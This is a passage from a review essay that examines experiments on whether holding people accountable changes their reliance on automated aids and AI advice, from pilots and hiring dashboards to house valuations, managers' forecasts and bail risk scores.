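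Another possible explanation has less to do with justification. Wilkins points out that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, and people are more compliant around authority. Some participants may have worked harder for that reason. If so, the effect could be much weaker for an operator alone on a night shift, whose supervisor will read the log next week. Wilkins also notes that the experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. This matters for monitoring work, where the same person may watch the same reliable system for years.

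### Assigned and felt accountability

The same kind of demand had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, flew simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers varied whether the pilots were accountable.

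Another analysis grouped the pilots by their own reports instead. Pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

The first comparison concerns assigned accountability, a demand that somebody else imposes, and the second concerns felt accountability. The researchers controlled who received the demand but not who felt accountable, so the study does not establish that felt accountability makes pilots careful or that airlines should try to instil it.

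Pilots who feel accountable may differ from their colleagues in many other ways. A conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, and might check just as often without the feeling. Checking could also affect how accountable pilots say they feel. If they described their feelings after flying, those who had just checked everything may have found it easy to say that they took their accountability seriously, while those who had missed a fault may have preferred to think it wasn't theirs to catch. The researchers also made the comparison post hoc, after seeing the data, which increases the risk of finding a pattern that is due to chance.

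Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If chance decides which pilots must justify their decisions, conscientious pilots should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in errors must come from the demand for justification. The experiment that found no effect is therefore better evidence about what an employer can achieve by imposing accountability, even though its result looks weaker.

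Even so, the null result does not show that accountability has no effect on pilots. Airline pilots already answer to captains, employers and regulators, and they may bring that expectation into a simulator, so being told that they will have to justify themselves may not be new to them. Students usually have less at stake in a simulator, so the same announcement could change their expectations more. This would explain why the student experiment found an effect and the pilot study did not, but so could differences in sample size or in the wording of the demand.

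Two earlier papers by the same team add less support than they seem to. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports much the same pattern in two groups of participants. According to its title, accountability causes the improvement, but the paper again compares people who felt accountable with people who didn't. The dates, authors and methods also suggest that these two papers describe some of the same participants as the later ones, so they are probably not independent evidence.

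When the pilots in the 1998 study described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. They expected a certain instrument reading to accompany a certain problem, and afterwards believed they had seen it. A supervisor who relied on such a sincere but mistaken account would conclude that the pilot had checked the automation carefully. Process accountability therefore works better with a record of what the operator looked at.

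### When the aid is often wrong

The aid in the NASA experiments was right most of the time, which gave people some reason to trust it. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) studied much less reliable aids. In it, 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task, a visual search in which a mistake could mean firing on their own side or missing an enemy. The aid was correct either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and some participants were held accountable while others were not.

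Participants with the 60 per cent aid made more identification errors than those with the 80 per cent aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable participants. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may protect people from the effects of a poor aid. People who expect to answer for their choices probably look at the picture themselves, so the quality of the advice matters less.

A difference between two groups can also disappear because the better group gets worse. If accountable participants distrusted both aids equally, they might have rejected good advice from the 80 per cent aid and lost some of its benefit. Shah and Bliss favour the more hopeful interpretation, which is plausible, but a test of careful checking should measure both under-reliance and over-reliance.

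The experiment was also small. With 52 people in four conditions, each group had about 13, and in groups that small a few unusually good or bad participants can produce or hide an effect. Still, the finding agrees in general direction with the student experiment of 2000 and comes from outside the original research group, so it has some value as a partial replication.

### Telling people that they are responsible

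Kupfer and colleagues studied the question in hiring rather than in cockpits. They asked 93 people, nearly all students, to imagine working in human resources and having to fill two jobs. For each job, a dashboard (a screen summarizing the data) rated ten applicants, and participants had ten minutes to choose the best five. They could base their choices on the first screen alone, or click through to each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and then to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

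The researchers put three mistakes into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognize the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

All participants received a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another read about a European data protection rule that gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Members of this group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the selection and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

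Software recorded which pages participants opened. In the first task, participants with only the basic description visited an average of 8.32 pages of detailed applicant information, and those with the warning about errors visited 15.18. The group with the message about responsibility visited 10.47, which was not significantly more than the group with only the basic description. The responsibility group also did not check significantly more in the second task, or choose better applicants in either task.

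The responsibility message had no detectable effect in groups of about 30 people, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one. In the first task, the responsible group visited about two more detail pages than people with the basic description, with a margin of error from roughly four fewer to eight more. That range includes the increase of nearly seven pages that the warning produced.

The choices were a poor test because every group picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average and so had little room to improve. This may also be why the warning about errors led to more checking but not better choices. Moreover, participants in the second task did their extra checking in the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the planted mistakes.

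In both this experiment and Skitka's study of crews, people became somewhat more careful after learning how the system or its users go wrong, but telling them they had a duty to check made no reliable difference. Knowing that a dashboard makes mistakes gives a person a reason to open a profile, whereas someone who knows only that the law requires checking may think a glance at the first screen is enough to comply.

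### Does such an instruction create accountability?

Kupfer and colleagues deliberately used the word responsibility, and their message was mostly about duty. Participants also expected to have to justify their reasoning when questioned, but the message did not say who would receive their answers, that anyone would judge them, or that a bad answer would have consequences. Students in experiments routinely fill in questionnaires, and many may have expected just another one. By comparison, the students in Tetlock's experiment on political opinions expected to defend their views on tape to another student.

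The researchers later asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.50 in the group with the message and 2.64 in the group with the basic description. This difference is hard to interpret because only the group with the message had read about that law, and the question combined a feeling with a claim about behaviour. The software recorded no reliable increase in checking in that group, though participants may have sincerely believed their answers, like the pilots who remembered cues that were never there.

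Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing effect. The first is that performance improves when people are accountable for their decision process, but not when they are accountable for the outcome. This fits poorly with their own instruction, which made participants accountable for process by leading them to expect questions about their reasoning. It also conflicts with the 2000 experiment, in which accountability for overall performance worked. The second, more convincing explanation is that people in experiments generally expect the researcher to evaluate them, so the comparison group may have felt accountable too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had encountered the same problem.

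Wilkins tried to keep his comparison group from feeling accountable by telling them that a broken hard drive had made it impossible to collect any data. The other group read in their training slides that an expert would interview them at the end and ask them to justify their strategies. Both groups, of 20 students each, then played a hospital scheduling game with a computer partner and rated from 1 to 7 how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The students who expected an interview averaged 5.55 and the others 5.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

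That might mean a line in a slide presentation did not make anyone feel accountable. Alternatively, Wilkins suggests, the expected interview may have put pressure on students and made them less confident, while the others could feel well prepared because no data existed to contradict them. But feeling ready for an interview isn't the same as expecting one. A student who dreads the expert's questions might feel both highly accountable and badly prepared. Wilkins wrote his own question because he had found no existing measure.

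Without a good measure of whether participants felt accountable, it is hard to tell whether a null result means that accountability didn't improve checking or that the experiment didn't create accountability. A better experiment would tell participants who will question them, what that person will judge and what depends on the answer, and would ask them before the task whether they expect to have to explain themselves. It would also record their checking directly, as Kupfer and colleagues did.

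### Experts and real stakes

Most of these participants were students doing unfamiliar work that did not matter to them, which could exaggerate the automation bias that accountability is supposed to reduce. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on AI systems that explain their output. It counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Several of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it.

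The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier experiments had no incentive to check. If so, accountability in the laboratory partly supplies a motive that professionals already have at work, and it would benefit them less. But the studies with experts differed from the others in participants' knowledge and the difficulty of the task as well as in motivation, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Expertise does not fully protect against automation bias, which Mosier and colleagues found among professional pilots in flight simulations.

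According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An employer could therefore make the system easier to check and correct, in addition to demanding explanations from people who fail to do so.

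Someone who checks the evidence may still follow the system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. Counts of clicks and pages, like those in the hiring experiment, can detect only the weak form. Accountability has a fairly clear way of reducing the weak form, by giving people a reason to look. Its effect on the strong form is harder to predict, because someone who sees that the gauge and the computer disagree still has to decide which would be easier to defend.

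## How does accountability change reliance on algorithmic advice and cooperation with AI partners?

People who expect to justify a decision may think hard about algorithmic advice and still not find out whether it is right. A pilot can check a computer's warning against a gauge, but much algorithmic advice concerns things no instrument can measure, such as what a house would sell for or how well a teacher will perform.

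Extra thought can therefore change their reliance in either direction. Suppose the benefits officer knows that an appeal body will question her about the claim that scored 87. She may read the sister's letter, realise that the deposits were a loan and rightly reject the score. With another claim, she may take neat paperwork as a sign of honesty and reject a correct score, much as irrelevant details distracted Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students. Or she may follow the score to look better, believing that the appeal body considers scores impartial and officers prejudiced. An employer who counts only how often she follows the system can't tell whether her decisions have improved.

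### Valuing a house for oneself or for a lender

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) tested how people use advice when somebody else will review the result. The study asked 410 online workers to imagine they owned a house and to estimate its value from photographs, a description and the prices of comparable houses. About half made the estimate for their own use, to decide whether to sell. The others had to report the value on a business loan application, which a lender would examine.

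After making an estimate, participants received advice from either Val Jones, an experienced estate agent, or eValEstate, a website that calculates values from past sales. Some also learned that 90 per cent of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. The study had a 2×2×2 design, with eight groups that combined two kinds of decision, two kinds of adviser, and a stated or unstated accuracy rate.

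The adviser's figure was always 6 per cent below the participant's own. Participants then gave a final estimate, from which the researchers calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − adviser's estimate)

Someone who first said $300,000 would receive advice of $282,000. Staying at $300,000 gives a weight of 0, switching to $282,000 gives 1, and settling on $291,000 gives 0.5. The table shows the average weights.

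| Adviser | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, accuracy not stated | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Estate agent, 90 per cent accurate | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, accuracy not stated | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90 per cent accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In every row, people who had to report to a lender (right-hand column) gave advice at least as much weight as those who did not, so accountability did not simply make people sceptical of advice. The biggest difference was for the algorithm with no stated accuracy, where the weight rose from 0.53 to 0.72. For the estate agent with no stated accuracy, it stayed at 0.58.

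Aghazadeh and colleagues expected that stating a high accuracy rate would make any adviser more persuasive, but less so for an algorithm whose advice people had to report. In the loan application, stating the rate increased the weight of the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but made no real difference to the algorithm's. They suggest that accountable people look more closely at details and notice that an adviser with a 90 per cent accuracy rate is wrong a tenth of the time. Earlier research had found that people forgive errors less readily in algorithms than in humans.

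However, borrowers relied on the algorithm about as much with the stated rate as without it, perhaps because they already relied on it heavily. The researchers doubt this explanation because the rate also did not make the algorithm seem more credible in the loan application, though it did make the agent seem more credible.

The experiment does not show whether the extra reliance was a mistake, because the advice was set a fixed percentage below the participant's own figure and not based on a true price. But if participants believed the stated accuracy rate, they had good reason to move nearly all the way to the adviser's figure, and even the borrowers who relied on advice most did not move that far.

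The two decisions also differ in ways other than accountability. Borrowers may fear being accused of dishonesty if they overstate a house's value on a legal document, and a lower figure is easier to defend whoever suggests it. This caution cannot fully explain the results, because it should also have made borrowers give more weight to the agent whose accuracy they did not know. The experiment also compares two fairly similar levels of pressure. The lender was imaginary, and participants' concern about being able to justify using the advice averaged 3.82 out of 7 in the loan version and 3.44 in the other.

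#### Wanting to look objective

Aghazadeh and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why borrowers favoured the algorithm. All 101 participants had to report a value to a lender. The researchers told some to aim for an accurate estimate and others for an objective one, and let them choose their adviser. Of those aiming for accuracy, 63 per cent chose the estate agent, while 54 per cent of those aiming for objectivity chose the algorithm. Overall, participants thought the human more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error.

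This fits Tetlock's idea that people adopt whatever their audience will accept. A borrower may think the agent is the better judge of houses but still prefer the website's figure, because a lender is less likely to suspect that it is biased in the borrower's favour. Other motives can lead people to prefer a human adviser. In a sales forecasting experiment, Aschauer found that managers preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, whom they could blame.

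The statistical evidence is not strong. The paper mostly reports one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the reported probability of getting such a result by chance. On the more common two-tailed test, that probability would be just under 0.05 for the pattern across the eight groups and about 0.08 for the effect of the objectivity goal on how strongly people preferred one adviser. The borrowers' greater reliance on the algorithm without a stated accuracy is statistically clearer, but it was not part of the researchers' hypothesis.

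People may rely more on advice without trusting it more. In *Managers' Trust in AI Expert Recommendations*, an honours thesis at East Carolina University, Carlson (2025) asked advanced accounting students to play the role of chief financial officers and gave each a recommendation from either a human or an AI expert. Half of each group also faced heightened accountability. The students trusted the human expert more, and accountability did not significantly change their trust in either source.

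Carlson's study and the house experiment measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Accountability could leave people's opinion of an algorithm unchanged and still make them use it more, if they think its advice will be easier to defend. Carlson's null result is also weak evidence that there is no effect, because it comes from a student project, but it does count against the hope that making managers accountable will by itself overcome their distrust of AI advice.

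### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also show selective adherence, which differs from automation bias because they follow a recommendation only when it agrees with a prejudice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) looked for both in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

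An experiment with 904 citizens also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance more when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction, an algorithm or an expert, made no significant difference. An accurate and unbiased algorithm could therefore still contribute to discrimination if officials act on its warnings about one group and disregard the same warnings about another.

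The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants they studied after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from ethnic minorities, of fraud. The publicity may have made officials expect scrutiny of any decision that looked discriminatory, which would be an effect of accountability. But civil servants also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and the researchers did not randomly assign exposure to the scandal.

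Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a direct test in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* The test repeats the earlier experiment but first tells some participants, chosen at random, that they will be accountable for their decisions. They hypothesise that this will reduce selective adherence. They have presented the design at a political science conference but do not appear to have published the result.

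Their hypothesis is reasonable, since people who expect questions from an unknown audience tend to examine their own reasoning. But accountability might leave selective adherence unchanged, or even increase it, if the audience shares the prejudice or will accept the prediction as a reason. Someone who wants to mark down a minority teacher may hesitate to do so on a hunch, but a prediction of poor performance gives them a respectable reason. Such an experiment therefore needs to establish what participants believe about their audience.

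### Sharing staff with a computer partner

People working with an AI partner must decide how much to help it, a choice they don't face when they only receive advice. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people in the hospital scheduling game from Wilkins's thesis. The participant and the computer each ran a hospital with its own waiting room. One type of patient needed a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and the other needed a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. Each side scored a point for every patient treated in its own hospital.

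Either hospital could give staff to the other, and the heavier workload switched between them every four minutes. The computer followed a tit-for-tat rule, sharing with participants much as they shared with it. So even participants who cared only about their own score had some reason to share, but every nurse they gave away left one fewer for their own patients.

Wilkins reports the averages over a 16-minute game for the students who expected an interview about their strategy and those who did not:

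| Average per game | Expected an interview | Did not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the computer | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the computer | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The accountable participants gave the computer about 50% more staff than the others did. Their own hospitals treated three fewer patients, and the computer's treated nearly five more. These three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the combined number of patients treated was not. Its margin of error runs from about two fewer patients to five more, so accountability clearly changed which hospital treated the patients but may not have increased the combined total.

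Wilkins takes the sharing as a sign that accountable participants were more engaged with the whole system and sometimes put the computer's needs before their own. Their workload ratings give little evidence that they tried harder. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated mental demand at 3.85 and effort at 3.10, compared with 3.75 and 3.40 in the other group, and neither difference was significant.

Participants may have chosen their strategy because it would sound good in an interview. Their goal in the game was to treat as many patients as possible, and it is easier to tell an expert that you helped the other hospital when it was busy than that you kept all your nurses. Wilkins took care not to suggest how accountable people should behave, but participants could still have guessed what an interviewer would approve of.

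Slower play might explain part of the accountable participants' lower personal score. Wilkins did not analyse speed in his thesis and named this as a limitation, since people who think more carefully might treat fewer patients. León and colleagues later reported that the accountable participants took longer to decide, so they could have lost points by giving staff away, by deciding slowly, or both.

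#### What the broken hard drive confounds

Only the accountable participants expected to explain their strategy in an interview. The comparison group also thought their play would not be recorded, because Wilkins had told them that a broken hard drive prevented data collection, whereas the accountable participants had no reason to doubt that the computer was recording them.

Being recorded might be enough to make people more generous, even if nobody asks them for a reason. The broken drive may also have made the session seem pointless, leading participants to treat it as a game and try to beat their own score. Potter's objection to experiments with anonymous comparison groups applies here too.

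A third group could distinguish between these explanations if its members knew that the computer was recording everything but expected no interview. If they shared about 14 staff, recording alone would explain the effect, and an employer could get the same cooperation from an activity log. If they shared about nine, the effect would depend on expecting an interview, and a log that nobody discusses with the operator would do little to increase cooperation.

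### Pay and pressure without an explanation

Accountability differs from high stakes, but the two are easy to confuse because accountability usually gives people something to gain or lose. Someone paid for each correct answer has a stake in the result but may never have to explain it. Accountability and high stakes can have opposite effects, as they did on overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's work.

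Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically why a rational person might follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. In their model, a correct answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Working out the answer oneself also costs effort, λ. If P_AI is the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right alone, the person does best to accept the advice whenever

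P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a mistake costs nothing, and the effort of thinking is as unpleasant as losing 0.6 pence. The last term is then 0.1. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time should accept advice that is right only 70 per cent of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Larger rewards and penalties narrow this gap, but it disappears only if thinking isn't unpleasant at all.

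A demand for reasons could also close the gap in a way the model leaves out. If an audience will not accept "the computer suggested it" as a reason, people have to examine the case even when they follow the advice. Since they then put in the same effort either way, they should accept the AI's answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as their own. If the audience does accept that reason, they still have an incentive to skip the work.

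Holstein and colleagues tested payments instead. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but could get a bonus of 6 pence for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

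| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.35 | 26.93 | 23.63 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but part of this reduction did not reflect a real change in reliance on the AI. Participants admitted choosing to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the bonus. Some matching answers must also have come from people who looked carefully and reached the same conclusion. A bonus based only on which button people press rewards both groups, whereas someone who asked for their reasons might be able to tell them apart.

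The effect on accuracy was small. The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on images that people tend to judge better than the AI, from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent, and by one point overall. The paper reports that both gains were highly statistically significant after it gave some participants' results more weight than others. But the first gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation and the second about a tenth, and with 60 people in each group, differences that small would ordinarily be hard to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the fall in acceptance is much stronger. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, which partly explains why participants completed fewer images.

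#### Losing money and running out of time

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their minds. They earned 50 cents for each correct decision. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents if they were wrong, and for others they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to be paid.

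The threat of losing money made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first judgement and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Under this threat, participants who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict were somewhat less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong.

Careful thought was unlikely to help much with this task. People in general detect fake reviews of this kind only 55 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance, and the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Someone who cannot tell a fake review from a real one will not necessarily do better by studying it longer. Accountability may have equally little effect on accuracy in such cases, though it might make people admit that they are guessing.

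*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate.

The deadline had worse effects than the penalty. Participants used about 20 of the 30 seconds allowed for each review, and their accuracy fell slightly. One wrote that they had just gone along with the AI in the timed cases. People who are held accountable at work often have heavy caseloads too, and a manager who demands both careful reasons and a fast decision may lose some of the benefit of asking for reasons.

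### Advice that comes with its own reasons

Language models can give a justification along with their advice. An accountable person might use the justification to find mistakes in the advice, or might just repeat it to a supervisor. Few or no completed experiments seem to have made people accountable for how they use a language model, even though many people now use these systems at work.

In the hotel review experiment, Haduong and Smith gave one group explanations written by ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT which verdict to explain, and it could argue for either verdict on the same review. Participants who received explanations were more accurate overall than those who did not. Without extra pressure, they were also better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this advantage disappeared when they faced a penalty or a deadline. The experiment does not show whether participants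 would have repeated ChatGPT's reasons or questioned them if they had to defend their decisions, because nobody asked them to.

In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) look more directly at accountability for an AI tool's mistakes, though the tool forecasts product demand from two numbers. The experiment is preregistered, and they expect to finish it in December 2027. They plan to recruit about 400 people and tell some that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. They will measure the weight of advice and the accuracy of the forecasts, so they should be able to tell whether any change in reliance makes the forecasts better.

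In a second experiment of the same size, Dharanikota and Ilango will separately vary who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. This could show whether monitoring has an effect by itself, which the hospital game could not show. But none of these conditions requires participants to explain a forecast to anyone, so testing the effect of having to give reasons will require another experiment.

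## When does fear of blame lead people to follow a system or to overrule it?

If a system's score favours suspending a claim, a benefits officer who wrongly suspends it can point to the score, but she has no such defence if she wrongly pays it. Fear of blame therefore pushes her towards following the system. It could push her towards overruling the system if she had to justify her decision to different people.

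### A model of the choice

A small model makes this more precise. It is an invented illustration, and none of the studies described below uses it. Suppose a worker has two options, such as suspending a claim or paying it. The system recommends one of them, and only one is right. The model needs three quantities:

- p is the probability, in the worker's own opinion, that the system is right;
- F is the sanction she expects for a wrong decision that followed the system;
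- O is the sanction she expects for a wrong decision that overruled it.

If she follows the system, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected sanction is (1 − p)F. If she overrules it, she is wrong with probability p, and her expected sanction is pO. A worker who cares only about keeping sanctions low will therefore overrule the system when pO is less than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

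p < F ÷ (F + O)

| Expected sanctions | She overrules only if p is below | Example |
|---|---|---|
| O equal to F | 0.5 | She picks whichever option she thinks more likely to be right |
| O four times F | 0.2 | At p = 0.3, she follows advice she thinks 70 per cent likely to be wrong |
| F four times O | 0.8 | At p = 0.7, she overrules advice she thinks 70 per cent likely to be right |

In the second row, F is 1 and O is 4. At p = 0.3, the expected sanction is 0.7 for following the system and 1.2 for overruling it, so she follows it against her own judgement. The third row shows the reverse case. It might describe an official in the Netherlands just after the childcare benefits scandal, when "the computer flagged the family" would have been a terrible excuse.

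Only the ratio of the two sanctions matters here, so an agency that doubles both leaves the threshold unchanged. But their size also matters if the worker minds being wrong for her own reasons, such as concern for the claimant. Suppose guilt adds 5 to her penalty for either kind of mistake. With F at 1 and O at 4, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and at p = 0.3 she now overrules the system. If the agency then makes both sanctions ten times as large, they outweigh her guilt, the threshold falls to 0.25, and she goes back to following the system.

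The model leaves out the effort of checking, any credit for being right, and the chance that nobody will notice a mistake. It treats p as fixed, though a worker who expects questions may read the file more carefully and change her mind about the system. F and O are only her guesses about her audience, and they may be wrong.

A low threshold for following the system doesn't prove that someone fears blame. If wrongly overruling the system does four times as much harm as wrongly following it, even someone with no fear of blame could sensibly follow it whenever the chance that it is right is above 0.2.

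### Managers with an excuse

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), came close to testing the model directly, because they varied the penalty for following bad advice and held the penalty for altering it constant. Their 143 participants were managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each had a budget and supervised at least one employee. The managers imagined running a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast next year's sales from five years of figures. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, recommended a forecast, which the managers could adjust.

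Both advisers recommended the same number. The researchers had deliberately made it a poor one by calculating it with a method that doesn't suit sales that grow every year.

Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10 per cent could expect the board to question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. But the researchers told some managers that they would not have to write a justification if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. If writing the justification is the only sanction that matters, F is zero for these managers, and one who cares only about sanctions should never change the recommendation.

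The study measured how far managers moved from the recommended figure, so a smaller adjustment means they followed the advice more closely. It did not calculate the weight of advice.

| Adviser | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no excuse for following | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, following excused | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, no excuse for following | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
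| AI, following excused | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With a human adviser, the excuse cut the average adjustment by nearly half, and the forecasts got slightly worse. With the AI adviser, the excuse had no such effect, and the adjustments were if anything a little larger. General distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to explain the difference, since managers rated the two advisers about equally competent and trustworthy, and treated both almost identically when they had no excuse.

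Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a computer. This is plausible in an office, but managers in the experiment had no superior to persuade, because the rule excused them equally whether their adviser was a human or a computer. They may have brought the expectation from their own jobs. Managers with the excuse also felt less responsible for the forecast whichever adviser they had, so it is odd that they followed only the human more closely.

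Managers' attitudes to the AI may have affected how much they changed its forecast. Among those with an excuse to follow it, managers who rated its social competence low changed the forecast by 6.85 per cent on average, compared with 4.48 per cent for those who rated it high. Despite its name, the social competence rating was based on questions about how comfortable the managers would feel interacting with such a system. The pattern is statistically weak (p = 0.071), and the comparison is between people who already differed in their attitudes.

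The main results also call for some caution. In the statistical model, the effect of the excuse with a human adviser is fairly clear (p = 0.008), but the difference between human and AI advisers is borderline (p = 0.059), and the increase in forecast error is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Across both kinds of adviser, the excuse had almost no relationship with how much managers adjusted.

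The group sizes are also suspicious. The researchers started with 225 managers and dropped everyone who failed a comprehension test. If the four groups started out about equal, the test removed many more people from the two groups with the excuse, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

Some managers may also have avoided writing 200 characters because they wanted to finish early, not because they feared blame. Aschauer and colleagues reply that a lazy manager would have used the excuse with either adviser, but that argument works only if the difference between the advisers is real. The financial stakes were also tiny, with total pay ranging from €1.25 to €1.92.

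The experiment provides reasonable evidence that having an excuse can make people stick with bad advice from another person. The evidence that an AI works less well as a scapegoat is much weaker. Some managers corrected the forecast even when they had an excuse not to, which they would not have done if they had cared only about sanctions.

### Handing over the whole task

The managers in *Managerial advice-taking* made the final forecast themselves. People can also let software do the entire job, which might distance them more from a bad result. In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) expected accountable people to avoid delegating in this way, because someone who will have to defend a decision has reason to make it personally and to know why if it goes wrong.

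Researchers asked 94 graduate business students about a program called TARA that would book their travel to job interviews. In one version of the description, TARA chose and booked a trip by itself, while in the other, the student had to approve the booking first. The researchers also varied how closely the university and the employers would monitor the arrangements, and whether students might have to justify them. The students then rated how accountable they would feel and how willing they would be to use TARA.

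Students who felt more accountable were more willing to delegate, contrary to the prediction. The relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.003) but modest, and trust in the program mattered far more. Stout and colleagues suggest that students saw TARA as "a scapegoat that can be blamed readily and without complaint" if a trip went wrong.

That is a guess, since the study included no questions about blame. It also fits poorly with another result: students preferred the version of TARA that needed their approval, even though approving a booking makes it harder to deny responsibility for it. Anyone who mainly wanted to blame the system should have preferred the version that acted alone.

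A more mundane explanation is possible, because in the scenario TARA would record the expenses in an account linked to the university and the employers. A student who expected an employer to query a taxi fare might well want a program that keeps the paperwork in order. The conclusion also rests on how accountable the students said they felt, not on which description they read. As with the pilots in the flight simulator, those who felt accountable may have been more careful people to begin with, who liked the idea of an organized assistant.

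### Mistakes that nobody can see

Bail hearings have much higher stakes, and they show why it matters what the system recommends. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions under which the defendant may leave jail before trial. Many American judges see a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or get arrested again.

The legal scholar Surden argues that a judge is safer following such a score. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes his example of a judge who releases a defendant with a high score, who then commits a crime. Critics can point to a seemingly precise number in the record that the judge overrode. A judge who followed the score could have cited the same number as a justification. In the terms of the model, O is larger than F. A judge who believes the public assigns blame this way has a reason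 to follow the score, whether or not the belief is correct.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a case in Milwaukee where a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

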